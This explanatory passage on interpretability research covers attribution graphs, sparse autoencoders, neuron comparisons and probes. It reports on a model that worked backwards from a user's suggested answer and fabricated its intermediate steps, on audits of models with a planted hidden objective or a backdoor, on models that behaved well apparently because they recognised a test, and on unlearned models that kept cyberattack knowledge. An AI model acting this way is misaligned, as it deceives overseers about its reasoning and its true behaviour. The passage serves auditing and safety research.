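The feature for 6 plus 9 also provides some of the best evidence that a label is right. It was active in places where no sum was visible, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding 36 to the year before that gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who had labeled the feature using only ordinary arithmetic problems would be unlikely to predict that it matters for citations, but the intervention confirms the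 connection once someone has noticed it.

One case resembles the medical diagnoses that such explanations might one day justify. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't mention it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested a symptom that suited a different illness. A doctor would recognise suspected pre-eclampsia as a good reason to ask about vision. But the case was a textbook example, and the researchers present it only as a proof of concept.

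In other cases, the graph showed a cause that helps explain why the model answered but should make people doubt the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When someone asked for a paper by a particular researcher, the model named a real paper by other people. The researcher's name seems to have been familiar enough to suppress the default features, although the model could not name any of that researcher's papers.

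In another example, a user suggested the answer to a calculation that Claude couldn't do. The written steps looked like an attempt at the calculation, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. Comparing the answers with and without the suggestion would have shown that the suggestion affected the answer. The internal features also showed how the model used the suggestion, which neither the comparison nor the written reasoning could reliably reveal.

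These negative findings require explaining less of the model's computation than positive ones do. Once a user learns that one bad cause determined Claude's answer about the paper, they can stop relying on that answer, whatever else the model computed.

### A satisfying account for one prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they describe as a biased sample. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model computes on that prompt.

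The researchers also decided for themselves what counted as a satisfying explanation. No outside judges compared the explanations with alternatives, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. They did settle the labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of an intervention, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is guaranteed, because the researchers hold the features fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

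A graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. When Claude had to name the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the features for opposites acted partly by changing which words the attention heads attended to, and the graphs omitted this step. If a diagnosis depends mainly on which line of a patient's record the model attended to, such a graph may leave out the most important part of the explanation.

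The work is also slow. A trained person can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but the interventions take more time. At two hours each, explaining 1,000 predictions would take one person about a year of full-time work. Researchers can give some of this work to AI agents, but someone then has to check what the agents produce.

Lindsey and colleagues also think that finding nothing alarming in a graph should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous, because the method could easily miss the relevant computation.

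### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor may only need to find one fact about the model that its developers would want to know, rather than explain every output. A feature can be a useful clue to such a fact even if it would make a poor explanation.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a game in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The organisers had first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The organisers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also began to exploit others described only in the documents. The teams knew none of this, but three of the four discovered the objective using sparse autoencoder features, unusual prompts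 and searches through the training data.

The organisers had planted the objective, so they could check the teams' answers, which is impossible with an ordinary model. But the game doesn't show how much the features contributed, because the three successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, and the fourth had neither. A team that found the invented documents in the training data would hardly need features to identify the objective.

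Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same kind of model with attribution graphs. To their surprise, features for the reward models' errors were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even where the errors were irrelevant. An auditor could therefore notice the objective in almost any conversation. But a feature that is always active can't by itself explain differences between outputs, such as why the model added chocolate to one recipe and not to another.

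More recently, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model on their own. Agents that could read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder did better than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded even without access to the training data. The descriptions contain false claims, but an agent can still use them because it can follow up many leads and discard most of them. Someone who wants to justify a prediction needs every cause they cite to be real.

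In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a model that had been trained further with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the models had a backdoor and misbehaved only when a certain trigger appeared. Others had learned bad behaviour in one narrow area and then showed it more widely, or had picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to it. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours, apparently because further training often reuses functions that neurons already had. The method requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor often doesn't have.

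### Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test

A model that refuses to do harm in a test may do so because it recognises that it is being tested. Like the scanner mark, that cause would be absent in ordinary use, so the refusal would not be a reliable basis for predicting the model's behaviour there.

In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic has used internal features to study whether a model behaves differently when a scenario looks like a test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious situations, and the model then behaved worse in some tests. *Neurons for Desperation*, an account of remarks by Jack Lindsey, also reports that some internal signals are active when a scenario looks like an evaluation, and that switching them off led to more bad behaviour.

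To interpret such a result, researchers need to know how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all. Suppose they run 1,000 tests in three ways:

| What the researchers suppress | Tests with harmful actions |
|---|---|
| nothing | 20 |
| random directions, equally strongly | 30 |
| features for recognising a test | 60 |

Of the 40 additional harmful cases in the last row, the disturbance alone could account for about 10. The other 30 suggest that the model sometimes behaved well because it detected the test. This invented result would not show that the model does harm in 5 or 6% of comparable real situations. The model might still detect some tests through other features, and real situations differ from tests in other ways.

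A model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written text. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026, natural language autoencoders produced descriptions in which the model took the situation for a test, although it had not written this. Such a description would be weak evidence on its own, because an artificial-looking scenario might be enough to make the verbalizer produce it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

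If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress a feature, that is good evidence that the model used the feature, and the feature's label is at least plausible. Coverage is poor, and nobody claims to have found everything that makes a model behave well. This may still be the most useful result about internal features so far, because it gives developers a specific reason to trust a test score less, which more tests of the same kind would not have revealed.

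### Knowledge that only seemed to be gone

Shone and Dunlap found that test scores also overstated the success of unlearning, a procedure some developers use to try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its other abilities. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the two researchers examined 23 public versions of models that had supposedly forgotten knowledge useful for cyberattacks. On the standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy had fallen towards the level of guessing, while their general performance had held up.

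The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. For example, a model may no longer reliably answer "B" but still assign the highest probability to the sentence next to B.

This number can be found from a model's output probabilities alone, without looking at internal features. The neurons help explain how the score fell. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times as strongly to text about cybersecurity as they had before unlearning, but still responded weakly to other text. They added noise that spoiled the answer but left the knowledge in place. With other unlearning methods, the model still seemed to compute the answer in its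 middle layers and suppressed it at the end.

In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. This comparison is a good causal test because it rules out the possibility that any repair would have helped. The study shows that a low score can be as misleading as a high one, though Infobae points out that it did not measure whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack and did not include Anthropic's commercial systems.

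### Features checked against biology

Scientists often want to use a network to learn about the world. For that, they need to confirm a feature with evidence from outside the network, even if it explains the network's output.

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, MIT researchers applied sparse autoencoders to a protein language model, which learns patterns in the amino acid sequences that make up proteins. They expanded a representation of 480 numbers into about 20,000 features, most of which were zero for any one protein. They then had Claude compare the features with what biologists already knew about the proteins, such as their families, functions and locations in the cell. Many features matched this knowledge, including one that responded to proteins that carry ions or amino acids across the cell membrane.

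The biological records come from outside the model, so the match supports the labels. The match doesn't show that the model uses a feature for a particular prediction, and it can confirm only what biologists had already recorded. A feature that matches no known category might be a discovery or an artifact of the dictionary, and finding out which would require new experiments.

In January 2026, Goodfire and its partners published a study of a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They concluded that the predictions depended heavily on how long the fragments were. They then built a simple classifier based on fragment length and tested it on a separate group of patients, where it also worked. This test did not involve the original model, so the pattern evidently exists in the blood samples and not just in the network.

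It is less certain whether fragment length is a sound reason for a diagnosis. The disease may change how cells break down their DNA. But fragment length can also depend on how a sample is handled, because blood cells that burst in a tube left standing release long pieces of DNA. If clinics handled samples from patients and healthy volunteers differently, the network would have found another artifact like the scanner mark. Testing a second group of patients helps rule this out only if their samples were handled differently from the first group's. Doctors would need larger studies before relying on the finding, but they now know what to measure, which they could not have learned from the model's accuracy.

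### Why a good detector is not yet an explanation

Sparse autoencoders have done worst where researchers compared them with simpler tools on practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. Classifiers based on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which read the original activations and need very little compute. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for now, partly because of this result and partly because of failures on other tasks and known defects such as absorption.

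Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using a large collection of classification tasks. They tried several conditions in which a dictionary ought to help, but in each one, logistic regression on the raw activations beat the autoencoder features on average across the data sets. The features at first seemed good at finding misleading patterns in data, which is what the hospital with the scanner mark would need, but simple methods without an autoencoder did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers admit that promising results repeatedly misled them until they looked for a stronger method to compare with.

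Raw activations have an advantage because an autoencoder can discard useful information. In the earlier example of the dog in a car, the activation contained a trace of water with a strength of 0.3, which the autoencoder set to zero. A probe on the raw activation could still have used that trace. The autoencoder's dictionary may also lack the right feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders tested on artificial data with known features recovered only 9% of those features.

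Some results have been better. In Anthropic's experiments on prompts about biological weapons, classifiers based on features could compete with those based on raw activations, although raw activations remained a strong and simpler choice. Shone and Dunlap tested individual neurons, which need neither a dictionary nor labelled examples. An AI agent or a simple search selected neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

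These comparisons measure how well someone can detect a property from a model's activations. They don't measure whether the model itself uses what the detector reads. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. A trained probe detects 97 of them along one direction, and a neuron detects 90, with equally few false alarms. Researchers then remove each from the activations and count the refusals again:

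| | Harmful requests detected | Refusals after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| trained probe | 97 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| neuron | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The probe is the better tool for a company that wants to block harmful requests, but the neuron is more useful for explaining why the model refused, because the model hardly uses the direction that the probe found. The probe may rely on a request's topic and tone, which are present in the activations but irrelevant to the refusal.

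Still, this is not enough reason to dismiss the negative results. Researchers had expected dictionary features to do well on new kinds of prompts because these were supposed to be the features the model itself uses. A probe can learn any pattern that happens to fit its training examples, while a true feature for harmful intent should also work on new kinds of prompts. The probes did better on those prompts, which is some evidence that the dictionaries had missed the right features or split them into pieces.

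Shone and Dunlap also found that adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This shows that the neurons can change what the model does, which brings them closer to an explanation. But to explain a particular refusal, someone would have to switch the neuron off for that request and see whether the model still refuses.
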